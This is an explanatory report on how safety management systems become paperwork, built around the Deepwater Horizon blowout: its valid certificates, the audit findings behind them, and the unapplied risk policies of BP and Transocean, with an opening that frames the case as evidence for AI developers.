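# When safety management systems become paperwork: offshore drilling evidence for AI developers

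## What a safety management system is and how it becomes paperwork

A safety management system is the set of written policies, assigned duties, procedures, checks and reviews that an organisation uses to control its hazards. Airlines, shipping lines, chemical plants and offshore oil companies have them, usually because the law or a customer requires it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence have recently begun to build similar systems. Some hold certificates for their AI management systems, and the largest publish rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards each level of capability requires.

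A safety management system can be complete on paper but have little effect on how people work. The best-known example is the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well beneath it blew out and eleven people died. The rig's owner had detailed safety manuals, but investigators found that it had not written the procedures its own policies required for two critical jobs on that well. Offshore drilling is useful for studying this problem because investigators could compare company emails, internal manuals and sworn testimony with what crews did.

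### One hazard, followed through the system

Oil and gas lie in the rock under high pressure. A drilling crew keeps them there by filling the well with a heavy fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, or the cement at the bottom of the well does not seal, oil or gas flows into the well. Drillers call this a kick, and it becomes a blowout if nobody stops it.

A company with a safety management system prepares for kicks before one occurs. In its policy, it commits to preventing them. It then assigns duties, which offshore are divided between two firms. The operator holds the lease and designs the well, while the drilling contractor owns the rig, employs most of the crew and has to control any kick. Engineers then assess the hazard by writing down what could cause a kick, what could follow from it and which barriers are in place. A barrier is equipment, an action or a rule meant to prevent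 a major accident or limit its harm.

Engineers often draw the result as a "bowtie", with causes on the left, the dangerous event at the knot and consequences on the right. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014) includes one for temporary abandonment, the job of plugging a finished well until a production platform arrives. For oil or gas to reach the pipe between seabed and rig, the cement at the bottom of the well has to fail, and the tests of it have to fail to detect this. The mud column has to be missing or too light. The crew has to overlook the changes in flow and volume that indicate a kick, which is oil or gas entering the well. The blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on the seabed, has to be left open by the crew or fail to shut in the well. The remaining safeguards are diverting the gas, avoiding a spark, cutting off the well in an emergency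 and evacuating the rig.

The blowout preventer is a safety-critical element, the British term for a barrier whose failure would greatly raise the risk of a major accident. Companies in British, Norwegian and Australian waters must identify these elements and write a performance standard for each. British rules also require a written verification scheme. Under industry guidance reproduced by the Chemical Safety Board, competent people should test each element on time, record what they find and repair defects quickly, and an independent person should review any temporary measures.

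Procedures set out what the crew must do each shift, such as comparing the amount of drilling mud pumped down the well with the amount that comes back. If more comes back than went down, something else is coming up with it. If an engineer ashore wants to change the mud, the plan or the crew, someone must assess the risk first, under a rule called management of change.

Incident investigation matters even when a kick ends harmlessly. In 2009 Transocean, the contractor that owned the Deepwater Horizon, reported six kicks in which mud and gas escaped onto a rig after passing the blowout preventer. It had 71 kicks in all. The Chemical Safety Board recommends counting all of them, which raises the rate from 0.05 to 0.6 per rig. A hazard assessment based only on the six would underestimate the risk by a factor of about twelve. An auditor might check a sample of the 71 reports to see whether anyone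 acted on them. In management review, the last step, senior people look at the investigations and audits and decide what to change, including the hazard assessment that began the process.

### How much safety is enough

No set of barriers removes all risk, so British and Australian law requires companies to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In 1949, the English judge Lord Justice Asquith gave the phrase its legal meaning by distinguishing what is reasonably practicable from what is physically possible. A company may decline a further precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so a precaution that costs slightly more than it is worth is still compulsory. The Australian safety scholar Andrew Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, concedes that the test is vague. Courts look to current industry practice for guidance,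 but a company that follows it can still lose if a safer method was practicable.

Some companies estimate how often their barriers will fail. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, one barrier fails one time in ten and a second fails one time in a hundred. The expected accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident in ten thousand years. This calculation holds only if the barriers are independent of each other and of the fault, and are in the condition the engineers assumed. If bad maintenance has left the second barrier useless whenever the first fails, the true rate is one accident in a hundred years. The paperwork then becomes dangerous in its own right, because it still shows the old figure and managers keep using it to make decisions.

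Injury rates, the usual safety statistics, would not reveal the difference either. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and minor injuries, while process safety is the control of rare, large accidents such as blowouts. Companies and regulators have long treated injury rates as the main measure of both, but evidence about process safety comes from events such as kicks, gas releases and overdue inspections, not from injury rates. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015), a review of the safety literature, cites a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 in which fewer reported incidents went with more deaths (a correlation of −0.82). The study did not cover drilling, and a low count may only mean that people had stopped reporting, but in either case a good injury record is poor evidence that a well is under control.

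### Inspections, audits, certificates and safety cases

People outside the industry tend to confuse these four. For a blowout preventer, an inspector checks the equipment itself, to see whether the valves close and hold pressure. An auditor examines the arrangements for keeping it working, such as who schedules the tests and whether the crew knows the procedure, usually from a sample of records and interviews. If a stated requirement is not met, the auditor records a non-conformity, and the company can lose its certificate over a major one.

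An authority or a certification firm issues the certificate to declare that the system met a given standard when its auditors checked. The certificate often stays valid for years, although the issuer has seen only the sample that the auditors examined.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough for a stated use. As Hopkins describes it, the company must show the regulator how it identified its hazards and why it chose one control over another, and the regulator accepts or rejects the argument before work may start. When Hopkins was writing, US regulators did not judge safety in this way before work began. Hopkins also wants officials to conduct site visits differently, by going through the bowtie diagram and checking that each control on it is in place, because without these checks a safety case may be "no more than a lifeless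 set of documents".

A rig can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, its blowout preventer may hold pressure today even though the owner has no plan to test it again.

### Why systems turn into paperwork

The Chemical Safety Board warned that under any regulator, companies may write performance standards and verification schemes and then shelve them, so that compliance becomes "a documentation exercise". Long before Macondo, sociologists had offered explanations for why a company would pay for a system and then not use it.

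Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt departments, programmes and procedures because laws, courts and public opinion treat them as signs of a responsible organisation, whether or not they help with the work. These general rules fit particular jobs badly, so managers keep the formal structure in place for outsiders and let staff settle informally how the work is done. Inspections then become ceremonial, because a serious one would reveal that the work doesn't follow the formal structure.

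Meyer and Rowan's 1977 paper includes safety programmes among its examples. On its account, people inside and outside an organisation assume in good faith that everyone else is doing their job, and accrediting bodies and government agencies assume it just as readily. Meyer and Rowan expect this pattern where outsiders find results hard to judge, as with schools. Blowout protection fits that description rather well, since a rig can go ten years without an accident whether its barriers are sound or decayed. But the paper offers a theory, and they decline to say whether such organisations are less effective overall.

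*The Audit Society* (Power, 1997) traces the rapid growth of auditing since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. Auditors cannot examine a whole organisation, so they check a part they can examine, the management system and its records. Organisations respond by producing more such systems, "regardless of demonstrable effectiveness", and the audit provides comfort.

Power studied finance, medicine and the environment, not drilling. *Is It Time, in the Process Industry, to Question the Limits of Audits?* (Le Coze and Dupré, 2012) extends the criticism to hazardous plants. Le Coze and Dupré recall that French officials, impressed by one accident investigation, asked why nobody did that kind of work before an accident. They answer that auditors examine the structure of a management system but seldom study the interactions among people, machines and firms that lead to accidents.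 There is some offshore evidence from after 2010 on how well audits work in practice.

Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) examines plans for disasters that nobody has experience handling, such as the US Post Office's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. The organisation has to have a plan, so its experts borrow assumptions from smaller, familiar emergencies and make promises they cannot keep. These "fantasy documents" persuade the public and the regulator that the danger is under control, but they are no use to the people who must respond.

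The oil industry's spill plans for Alaska show how this works. According to Clarke's 2010 essay, *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, the planners expected skimmers to collect 1,000 barrels of a 4,000-barrel spill and shore crews to collect 1,500, with all but 100 of the rest dispersed or evaporated. That would mean recovering over 60 per cent of the oil. Clarke would call 20 per cent a success and knew of no response on open water that had achieved it. In a review of Clarke's book *Mission Improbable*, Mauro Guillén (2001) complains that Clarke wavers on whether such plans are merely useless or do harm. Guillén suspects they do harm, because people who believe in a plan become less watchful. He also notes that Clarke describes several disasters in which realistic planning helped.

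A less cynical explanation comes from ergonomics. In *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, Hollnagel and Clay-Williams distinguish how people think a job should go from how those who do it experience it, without assuming that either is wrong. Engineers ashore cannot foresee every condition on a rig, so the crew adjusts. The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) treats the resulting gap as natural, but as something the operator and contractor should narrow. Dekker and Pitzer object to calling such adjustments violations, since crews also depart from procedures on the days when nothing goes wrong. That seems right, but the adjustments become a problem when the people who write the procedures never hear about them. The manual then gradually stops matching the job, and experienced workers stop opening it.

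The number of processes can make this worse. In 2008, two years before the blowout, Macondo's operator, BP, warned that it had "too many risk processes" and that they had become too cumbersome to manage, according to Dekker and Pitzer.

These explanations can all be true of one company, but they imply different remedies. If the manual no longer matches the job, managers can learn a good deal by asking the crew. If Power is right, a company that responds to a bad audit by creating more records makes its position worse.

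### What counts as a paper system

In this report, a paper system is a safety management system that is documented, and often certified, but does not govern what people do. In a working system, people change decisions because of information the system produces, and they find and correct its faults in time.

An accident at a company with thick manuals can have causes other than a paper system. Some companies have no system, so nobody is assigned to watch the mud. Others have a bad system that people follow, such as a procedure that has the crew watching the wrong tank. Dekker and Pitzer note that strict compliance with procedures has killed people. A good system can also be overwhelmed when sound barriers and a trained crew meet pressures that no reasonable assessment would have predicted. In a paper system, the handbook requires constant monitoring and an auditor has seen the handbook, but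 for months the crew has been too busy with other jobs to monitor anything. Rewriting the handbook could fix a bad procedure, but it wouldn't give this crew time to monitor.

Telling these apart after an accident is hard. Investigators know the outcome, and they can find lapses in any organisation. Le Coze and Dupré quote the remark that "most organisations operate in a degraded mode most of the time". One skipped procedure is therefore weak evidence that a safety management system has become paperwork. Supporting that claim requires evidence that the lapse was normal, that people with authority could have known of it, and that it prompted no response. The claim also fits parts of a system better than whole companies. A rig may have an active programme to prevent falls and dropped tools but treat management of change as paperwork.

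Drilling operations still need documents. Crews change shift, contractors change rigs, and two firms that share a well need the same account of what comes next. People also need a written standard to show that practice has departed from it. But in one ranking of safety programmes that Dekker and Pitzer cite, written policies, record-keeping and emergency planning were among those with little effect, while support from senior managers was among the most useful. The Chemical Safety Board agrees that procedures "are not safety barriers on their own".

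Four days before the Macondo blowout, BP sent the rig a plan that left out the negative test, which checks whether the cement at the bottom of the well is holding. Transocean's senior manager on board insisted on one anyway, later explaining that "it was my policy to do a negative test before displacing with seawater". The crew ran the test but misread it. Transocean's well control handbook did not cover negative tests at the time, and the Chemical Safety Board could not say whether a different manager would have had the same personal policy. The July 2011 edition of the handbook requires the tests.

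## The Deepwater Horizon's valid certificates and the defects behind them

The crew accepted the misread test and kept preparing to leave the well. On the evening of 20 April 2010, four managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, about 40 miles off Louisiana, partly to congratulate the crew on its safety record. At about 21:50, mud and gas shot up from the well onto the drill floor. The crew sent the flow into a separator that could not handle the pressure, instead of a line that led over the side, and gas spread across the decks. One explosion hit the drill floor. A second, in or beside an engine room, cut all electrical power, so nobody could run the fire pumps. A supervisor pressed the control that should have closed the well and disconnected the rig from it, but the signal never left the panel.

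Eleven people died and 115 escaped, 16 of them with injuries. The rig burned until it sank on the morning of 22 April, and oil ran into the Gulf for 87 days.

On the night of the explosion, the Deepwater Horizon had every valid safety document that international, Marshall Islands and US rules required. The fullest account of the defects behind those documents is the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking*, released in April 2011. The report begins when oil and gas reached the drill floor and leaves the causes of the blowout to a second volume by another agency, so it mainly covers how well Transocean had prepared the rig and crew for an emergency.

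### Who vouched for the rig

As the rig's owner, Transocean was mainly responsible for its safety. It registered the rig in the Marshall Islands in 2005. Under maritime law, the country where a vessel is registered, called the flag state, must check that the vessel meets international rules. The Marshall Islands delegated all of this work to two classification societies, private organisations that shipowners pay to survey their ships. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) surveyed the structure and machinery and issued most of the certificates, while Det Norske Veritas (DNV) audited the safety management system. No Marshall Islands official ever inspected the rig.

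Coast Guard officers came aboard about once a year to look at the certificates, test some safety devices and watch a drill. They accepted the safety management certificates as evidence that the system met the rules. They would look further only if they had "clear grounds", such as crew members who did not know their duties or serious, long-standing defects in critical equipment.

The rules for that system are in the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which has applied to self-propelled drilling rigs since July 2002. Under the Code, a company holds a Document of Compliance, which covers its management as a whole, and each of its vessels holds a Safety Management Certificate. If the company loses its Document of Compliance, all its vessels lose their certificates too. The flag state, or the society acting for it, should withdraw the relevant certificate when there is evidence of a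 major non-conformity. Coast Guard officers who find a major non-conformity on a foreign rig should order the rig to stop drilling. Smaller defects can add up to a major non-conformity if together they show that the company is not applying the Code systematically.

ABS and DNV needed to share information for this to work, because an ABS surveyor might find a broken pump that suggested a management failure. A rule of the societies' international association requires the surveyor to report such a finding to the society that issued the safety management certificate.

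The rig's missing weight survey shows how an error could pass from one certifier to the next. The international code for drilling rigs and the rig's own operations manual both required a survey of the rig's total weight every five years, because an overloaded rig can become unstable. Transocean had not done one, but ABS issued the rig's main safety certificate in 2006 without any evidence of a survey, and the Marshall Islands did not notice. The Coast Guard then relied on the ABS certificate to issue its own. Coast Guard regulations still referred to a 1979 edition of the code, which did not require the survey.

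### What the auditors found

Two private teams inspected the rig much more thoroughly than any official did. BP, which had hired the rig, sent five people for five days in September 2009. Transocean hired ModuSpec, an inspection firm, to survey the rig's condition. ModuSpec's five inspectors spent two weeks on board and finished six days before the blowout. The U.S. Coast Guard investigators compared these results with those of the official visits.

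| Date | Who looked | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | Coast Guard, annual examination | No discrepancies |
| September 2009 | BP's audit team | 390 overdue maintenance routines; three bilge pumps tested, none working properly |
| 14 December 2009 | ABS, start of its annual surveys | An engine that kept running when its low-oil-pressure cut-out should have stopped it; one thruster out of service; cranes leaking enough oil to be a fire hazard |
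| 17 December 2009 | ABS, inspection for the Marshall Islands | No deficiencies |
| March 2010 | BP's follow-up | Many of the September items still open |
| 1–14 April 2010 | ModuSpec's condition survey | Leaking seals on all eight thrusters; two watertight doors out of order; blowout preventer parts last certified in December 2000 |

ABS made both December entries in the same week. An inspection for the flag state may not cover engine cut-outs, but a Marshall Islands official who read only that report would not have learned of the faults ABS had just found. Coast Guard records were hardly better. Officers entered only broad categories of equipment, so investigators could not later determine which systems their own colleagues had examined.

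The 390 maintenance routines in BP's audit were each more than 30 days late and added up to 3,545 hours of work, about 89 forty-hour weeks for one person. Many were high priority. Some of the backlog was work that nobody needed to do, because Transocean had moved the rig to a new maintenance database after a merger, and the database contained duplicate routines and jobs for equipment that was not on board. This makes the crew look less negligent, but it is still a flaw in the system, since a planner who cannot tell real jobs from unnecessary ones will have trouble seeing which important job is late. The crew had also neglected necessary work, including the monthly check of the ventilation dampers, which they had not done since July. When BP's auditors tried 26 of the dampers, six failed.

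The handling of earlier audit findings is stronger evidence of a paper system. BP had audited the rig in January 2008, and Transocean had since reported a number of the findings as closed. In September 2009 the auditors found that some of these faults had returned and that Transocean had never properly dealt with others. Transocean had also rejected some findings without showing how it would control the risk. BP had not checked the closures. At the end of March 2010, six months after the 2009 audit, many of that audit's findings were still open, although BP had wanted most of them resolved within two months.

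An industry standard called for the blowout preventer to be inspected and certified every three to five years, but its manufacturer, Cameron, had last certified some of the parts on 13 December 2000. Transocean said that it used a better method, maintaining the device according to its condition rather than a calendar. That approach can be sensible, but Transocean had not properly documented the programme or its terms, and the investigators found no evidence that it had consulted Cameron before departing from Cameron's schedule. BP's auditors had also asked for an overhaul of several original parts by the end of 2009, and there is no evidence that Transocean carried it out.

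The evidence on alarms conflicts. BP's auditors reported in 2009 that "no single person could account for which alarms" the crew had overridden, or why. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that the crew routinely set certain gas detectors to report to a panel without sounding, so that false alarms would not wake people. Yet ModuSpec found on 14 April that no gas detectors were inhibited except those being serviced. The crew may have improved its practice after the audit, or ModuSpec may have inspected on a day when fewer detectors than usual were inhibited. The evidence is clearer for a second override, on an automatic system that cut electrical power if the ventilation failed and gas might get into an enclosed space. Someone told the chief electrician that the crew had overridden it for five years and that every other rig in the fleet did the same. If that is right, the override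 was normal practice, and nobody acted on it even though people with authority had years to find out.

### Drills, training and fear of blame

The crew held fire and evacuation drills every week, as required, and turned up on time, so an auditor who checked only whether the weekly drills took place would have found no fault. But the drills were always on the same day at the same hour, and drilling personnel could miss them. Transocean also ran well control drills for 16 people, but never one in which a blowout led to a fire and an evacuation. The crew's drill reports contain complaints such as "Drills need to be treated as the real deal".

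The rig's master, or captain, testified that his training in the safety management system was a set of slides he had viewed shortly before the accident. He could not remember what was in them, or whether the system was in a binder or on a computer.

Under the ISM Code, every company must also appoint a "designated person" ashore, who monitors safety on each vessel and has direct access to top management. At the hearings, Transocean's designated person for North America showed very little knowledge of the Code and could not explain how the company complied with it. A witness questioned by government lawyers may do badly for reasons other than ignorance. But six months before the accident, Transocean's ISM manager had told an internal committee that the company was struggling to keep track of its ISM documents and certificates, and that staff were only beginning to understand the Code better.

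In March 2010 Transocean hired another classification society, Lloyd's Register, to survey the attitudes of staff in its offices and on its vessels. Of those who took part, 43.6 per cent said they worked with a fear of reprisal if an incident or near miss occurred, and nearly 40 per cent believed the company used investigations to assign blame. These figures cover several sites, so they do not measure fear on the Deepwater Horizon itself. Transocean deserves some credit for commissioning the survey, since managers who want only paperwork do not usually ask such questions. The results arrived too late for anyone to do much about them. Fear of reprisal may help explain why no crew member reported the rig's condition to the Coast Guard or used the company's rule that anyone may stop unsafe work.

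The rig's emergency response plan contained a false entry. According to the plan, Transocean had enrolled the rig in an ABS service that keeps a computer model of a ship and can quickly calculate whether it will stay afloat after damage. When investigators contacted ABS in February 2011, it had no record of the rig in the programme. The false entry made no difference on the day because the people in charge of the response did not know the plan. While the rig burned, salvage engineers at Transocean's emergency centre looked for such a model and asked the company's naval architects to build one, but nobody called ABS. One coordinator testified that he was not familiar with the term "vessel response plan", and the responders had hired a different salvage company from the one named in it. Like Clarke's fantasy documents, the plan reassured its readers ashore without helping the responders.

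### Two incidents that never reached DNV

On 26 May 2008 workers removed a five-foot length of twelve-inch pipe from a seawater line on the Deepwater Horizon. They had cut the power to the pump but had not secured the valves that kept the sea out. Somebody later opened a valve, and water flooded one of the rig's four columns. Transocean moved 77 people to standby vessels, and the damage came to $920,000. A permit to work, the written authorisation that shows others what is out of service, is meant to prevent this kind of accident. A breakdown in such a system also contributed to the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988.

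Transocean reported the flooding to the Marshall Islands. An official there asked to be told of any corrective measures, but the registry did not investigate, because its policy was to investigate only accidents that met an international definition of "serious". An ABS surveyor visited to assess the damage and returned to watch the repairs. On the survey form, the surveyor marked the rule on notifying DNV as not applicable to the vessel. According to the form, that answer was correct only for vessels that did not need a safety management certificate, but the Deepwater Horizon needed one and had one. The surveyor had apparently concluded that the ISM Code did not cover the rig, and DNV was not told about the flooding.

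Under US law, a foreign rig had to report an accident to the Coast Guard only if somebody died, five or more people were hurt, or an injury disabled someone for more than 72 hours. An American rig had to report any flooding that affected its seaworthiness, or any damage above $25,000. According to the investigators' timeline, Transocean told the Coast Guard about the flooding anyway. The timeline lists no resulting inquiry, and the Coast Guard's examination that October found no discrepancies.

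Less than three months after the flood, on 7 August 2008, two main engines tripped and the rig lost all electrical power for about two minutes. The Deepwater Horizon drilled without anchors. Eight electric thrusters held it in place over the well, and without them it could drift until it tore away from the pipe below. The weather did no harm that day. The chief engineer told ABS about the power loss. According to the master's email, ABS replied that it "did not need to get involved with the situation".

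The crew blamed a faulty governor, the device that controls an engine's speed. An ABS manager later testified that one failed governor should not black out a rig of this class, so something else was probably wrong too. Transocean never investigated far enough to find out what it was. It did send the governor to the engine maker, Wärtsilä, whose inspectors found in November that it was more than 15,000 hours past its recommended maintenance. This was evidence of neglected maintenance on critical equipment ten months before BP counted the overdue routines. ABS did not tell DNV about the blackout either.

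A DNV auditor who knew of both events would have had reason to examine the permit system and the maintenance records, which were both still in doubt a year later. In July 2009 a Transocean audit questioned who should run the permit system in an emergency, and in September BP's auditors asked for further proof that it worked as intended. The U.S. Coast Guard investigators conclude that the known defects, taken together, could or would have amounted to a major non-conformity, but that "no one entity" had all the information.

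That is true of the inspectors but not of Transocean, which had BP's audit, ModuSpec's survey, its own internal audits, DNV's findings and the reports on both incidents. It also had an earlier warning from a regulator. In March 2007 the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway spent four days auditing how Transocean managed maintenance in Norway. It found that the company did not meet the rules on either maintenance or handling non-conformities, and issued an order within two weeks. So a short audit could detect the problem, at least when the auditors looked at maintenance itself and had the power to order changes. Management review is meant to bring such reports together and act on them, but the same sort of finding kept recurring.

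### DNV's endorsement on 21 April

DNV had its own warnings. Each spring it audited Transocean's offices to decide whether the Document of Compliance should remain valid. In April 2009 it found that another rig, the Transocean Driller, had received eight non-conformities, and it found no evidence that Transocean had completed the plan to correct them. DNV recorded this as an ordinary non-conformity. The Coast Guard investigators call that unacceptable, since a company that does not correct its non-conformities fails at the system's central task. Their report is inconsistent, however, and elsewhere lists the same failure as a major non-conformity. Transocean raised the unfinished plan again in its internal audit of March 2010.

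In its 2009 audit, DNV also noted, not for the first time, that Transocean's manuals did not clearly state the master's overriding authority on safety, a statement the ISM Code requires. The finding looked minor, and an auditor can identify such a defect by reading documents in an office. Transocean did not correct it before the accident.

On 21 April 2010, while the Deepwater Horizon burned a few hundred miles away, DNV endorsed Transocean's Document of Compliance in Houston. DNV defended the decision in a letter that December, writing that "ISM Code audits are management system audits and not accident investigations" and that at the time it had no objective evidence that failures in the safety management system had caused the accident. Withholding the endorsement would in effect have restricted all of Transocean's vessels around the world.

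This argument has some merit. Nobody knew on 21 April why the well had blown out, and an auditor should not withdraw certificates on the basis of news reports. But DNV only had to decide whether Transocean's system complied with the Code, not what had caused the fire, and its own files contained a corrective plan that it had found unfinished a year before. The Code also lets the annual check take place up to three months before or after the certificate's anniversary, so DNV may have been able to wait a few weeks. It had little incentive to do so. The owner pays the classification society, which does only the work the owner requests. The only sanction available was also drastic, and an auditor in that position will tend to find that problems are not serious enough to justify it.

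### The replies

Transocean rejected the findings. Its spokesman, quoted in HeraldNet's *Driller gets some blame in Gulf oil spill* (2011), said that the Coast Guard had inspected the rig seven months before the blowout and certified that it complied fully with the marine safety standards, and that documents in the Coast Guard's possession refuted key findings. The Coast Guard's timeline puts the last annual examination in June 2009, nearly ten months before the blowout. The inspection is fair grounds for criticising the Coast Guard, but citing it in the rig's defence is circular, because the officers had accepted the safety management certificates without examining the system behind them.

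Kunzelman's *Transocean contributed to Gulf disaster* (2011) reports that the Marshall Islands' maritime administrator accused the investigators of relying on "conjecture and speculation". A senior Marshall Islands official told the press that the criticism was "a bit of the pot calling the kettle black", because the Coast Guard also lets third parties inspect ships. The Coast Guard does let ABS and other societies inspect some American vessels under its own programme, and its investigators admit that this has left it with few people who know how to inspect drilling rigs. But Coast Guard officers still visit the vessels in that programme from time to time, while nobody from the Marshall Islands administration had ever been aboard the Deepwater Horizon to check the societies' work.

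The registry also objected that the investigators had not clearly separated the causes of the disaster from observations that might improve future safety, Professional Mariner reported. The registry's own investigators, in a report published in August 2011, blamed the crew for not following well control plans and not reacting to signs of imminent disaster, according to *Missed Warnings Caused Deepwater Deaths* (Rivoli, 2011).

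The Coast Guard's Commandant partly sided with the Marshall Islands. The Coast Guard normally publishes an investigation only after the Commandant has reviewed it, but according to papers published by the House Natural Resources Committee, it released the April report before the review for the sake of transparency. The Commandant responded in September. *U.S. Coast Guard Issues its Final Action on the Deepwater Horizon* (2011), a summary of the response by the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes general agreement with most of the report. The Commandant did not accept that the Marshall Islands had failed to ensure the rig's compliance, because the investigators had not identified any specific instance in which it fell short of international guidelines, though the guidelines themselves might need improvement. The Commandant put off many of the detailed rule changes for further study, but approved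 an evaluation of safety cases as a way to regulate fast-changing technology.

The Commandant and the investigators disagree only about whether the flag state broke the rules, and the bilge pumps were defective either way. If the Commandant is right, the result is in one way more worrying, because a flag state could follow the international guidelines, never visit the rig, and still have a full set of valid certificates for a vessel in this condition.

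### Which defects mattered on the night

The complaint about mixing causes with observations has some basis, because the investigators tend to list everything they found together. None of the defects in their volume caused the blowout. At most, they could have made the explosions, the escape or the sinking worse.

The strongest case that these defects contributed to the disaster is the response to the gas alarms. When the alarms went off on the bridge, nobody told the engine control room to shut down the engines or used the emergency shutdown system. The officer on watch had not been trained in when to use it. The second explosion came from the engine area, and the investigators think a prompt shutdown might have delayed or prevented it, although they cannot show that the engines ignited the gas.

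The permit system is another defect that may have mattered. That evening a repair team was working on a pump in the mud pump room. The bridge did not control the log of such jobs, so its officers did not know anyone was in the room and did not call to warn them. In Transocean's July 2009 audit, auditors had raised nearly the same problem when they asked what would happen to the permits if the senior drilling supervisor who kept them had to go to the drill floor. The investigators believe that bridge officers with the log would probably have warned the team, but it is unknown whether the men would have had time to get out.

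The confusion over command on the Deepwater Horizon probably mattered less than it first appears. One manager was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and the master took over in an emergency. After the explosions, the master asked that manager for permission to disconnect from the well. The investigators connect this confusion to a "clerical error" by the Marshall Islands, which in 2009 had put the rig in a category that allowed split command. But Transocean's operations manual had divided command this way since 2001, so the error can't have created the arrangement. The supervisor at the panel had already tried to disconnect without waiting for permission, and the system had not responded. Clear authority would have helped only if someone had used it before the explosions.

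Other defects could have contributed, but the evidence sank with the rig. ModuSpec found badly corroded electrical equipment in areas where gas might collect. Any of it could have ignited the gas, but so could several other things. Faulty watertight doors may have hastened the sinking, though the survivors had left the rig long before. The overridden gas detectors seem less important, since many gas alarms reached the bridge. The blowout preventer failed to seal the well, but the Coast Guard's volume does not show that its overdue certification was the reason. HeraldNet mentions a separate inquiry that pointed to a faulty design.

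The remaining findings are evidence only about the safety management system. No one died because of the 390 routines as a group, the designated person's poor testimony, the fear recorded in the Lloyd's Register survey or the false entry in the response plan. These findings are in one respect more useful than the proven causes, because anyone who asked could have found almost all of them before the accident. An investigator who kept only the proven causes would have little to tell the owner of a rig that has not had an accident.

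The international code for rigs allowed some of the features that did the most harm. All the fire pumps ran on electricity, so they were useless once the power failed. The walls around the drill floor could slow a fire but not withstand a blast, and most of the injuries occurred in the living quarters behind them. The air intakes of all six engine rooms were close enough together for one gas cloud to reach them all, and the gas detectors did not stop the engines automatically. The certificates were accurate on these points, and a more thorough auditor would have had no grounds to object.

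## The risk policies BP and Transocean had but did not apply at the Macondo well

The certificates covered the rig, but the blowout began in the well. For the well, BP and Transocean relied on their own policies, which set out how to assess a dangerous job, who should approve a change of plan and how far to reduce the risk of a blowout. US law required very little of this in April 2010. An operator in the Gulf of Mexico could drill a well without a documented safety management programme, and the industry's guide to writing one was voluntary.

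The Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean both had rigorous corporate risk policies, but neither made sure anyone carried them out at Macondo. The board could show this in more detail than earlier investigators because many internal documents came out only in 2013, through the spill litigation and after a federal court ordered Transocean to comply with the board's subpoenas.

The Chemical Safety Board lists ten parts of a good management of change programme. The regulator required none of them before the blowout, but eight were already in both BP's and Transocean's policies, including reviewing a change's effect on safety, getting approval and training the people affected. The regulator made those eight compulsory after the blowout.

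### Transocean's risk tools

Transocean's planning method, called THINK, required more work for more dangerous jobs. For a low-risk job, a worker could think it through alone or talk it over with colleagues. A more complex job needed a written plan that a supervisor checked. For a safety-critical job, the people involved had to write a "Task Specific THINK Procedure" and assess the risk of each critical step. Transocean listed 106 operations that needed such a procedure, including negative tests and the temporary abandonment of a well. Staff ashore had more elaborate tools for assessing whole rigs, such as structured hazard studies, a major hazard risk assessment and a safety case.

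The company gave its staff little help in choosing among these tools. Its manual required every vessel to have a major hazard risk assessment, a safety case or a similar document called an operations integrity case, but did not explain when to use each. Under THINK, workers also judged for themselves how risky a job was, so a crew that considered a job routine had no reason to write anything down. Lloyd's Register reviewed the system in April 2010 and found that offshore workers were confused about the tools.

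Transocean had completed only a generic major hazard risk assessment for the Deepwater Horizon. Company policy required regular updates, but nobody had revised the assessment since 2004. It rated an event as unlikely if it was known to have happened somewhere in the industry, and as moderately likely only if it had happened on the Deepwater Horizon itself. Because the rig had never had a blowout, the assessment rated one as unlikely, though "extremely severe." That made a blowout a medium risk, and the assessment recommended nothing further.

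Transocean had also weakened the ALARP test by dropping the requirement to adopt a safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Its manual required staff only to judge whether the reduction in risk justified the cost and effort.

After the accident, Transocean's own technical staff concluded that the assessment was less effective than those other countries require. They explained that regulation had influenced how deeply the company analysed its hazards, and that US rules had not required the stricter tools. The Chemical Safety Board argues that this undermines Transocean's claim to have reduced risk as far as practicable, because a better method that a company already uses for the same work in another country is plainly practicable. That argument is hard to answer, but Transocean's risk assessments still had weaknesses where it did use the better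 tools. In 2009 the British regulator inspected several of its rigs and found that the company had not adequately addressed human failure in its risk assessments, particularly for major hazards.

### BP's new system and the rigs it hired

BP wrote its stricter policies after explosions and fires at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 in March 2005. The Chemical Safety Board and the independent Baker Panel both stressed in their 2007 reports that BP had to manage process safety separately from personal safety. BP responded with its Operating Management System (OMS), which replaced an older company-wide system in 2008. Each part of the business had to identify its process hazards, update a register of risk-reduction measures every year and compare its practice with company standards.

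In 2008 BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told shareholders that the company had begun to introduce OMS across all its operations. But the Gulf drilling department was only starting to use it in 2010, after BP had planned Macondo and begun to drill. BP trained its Gulf well site leaders, who represent the operator on a rig, in the new drilling rules on 14 and 15 April, days before the blowout. It planned to bring risk assessment in the Gulf up to the company standard in June, and new process safety terms in Transocean's contract were due to take effect on 18 September.

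BP deserves somewhat less blame for not yet having introduced the new rules than it would for ignoring them. But it missed chances to introduce them sooner. When it amended the Deepwater Horizon contract in September 2009, it added safety terms from the old system, although it had already drafted OMS terms for offshore rigs.

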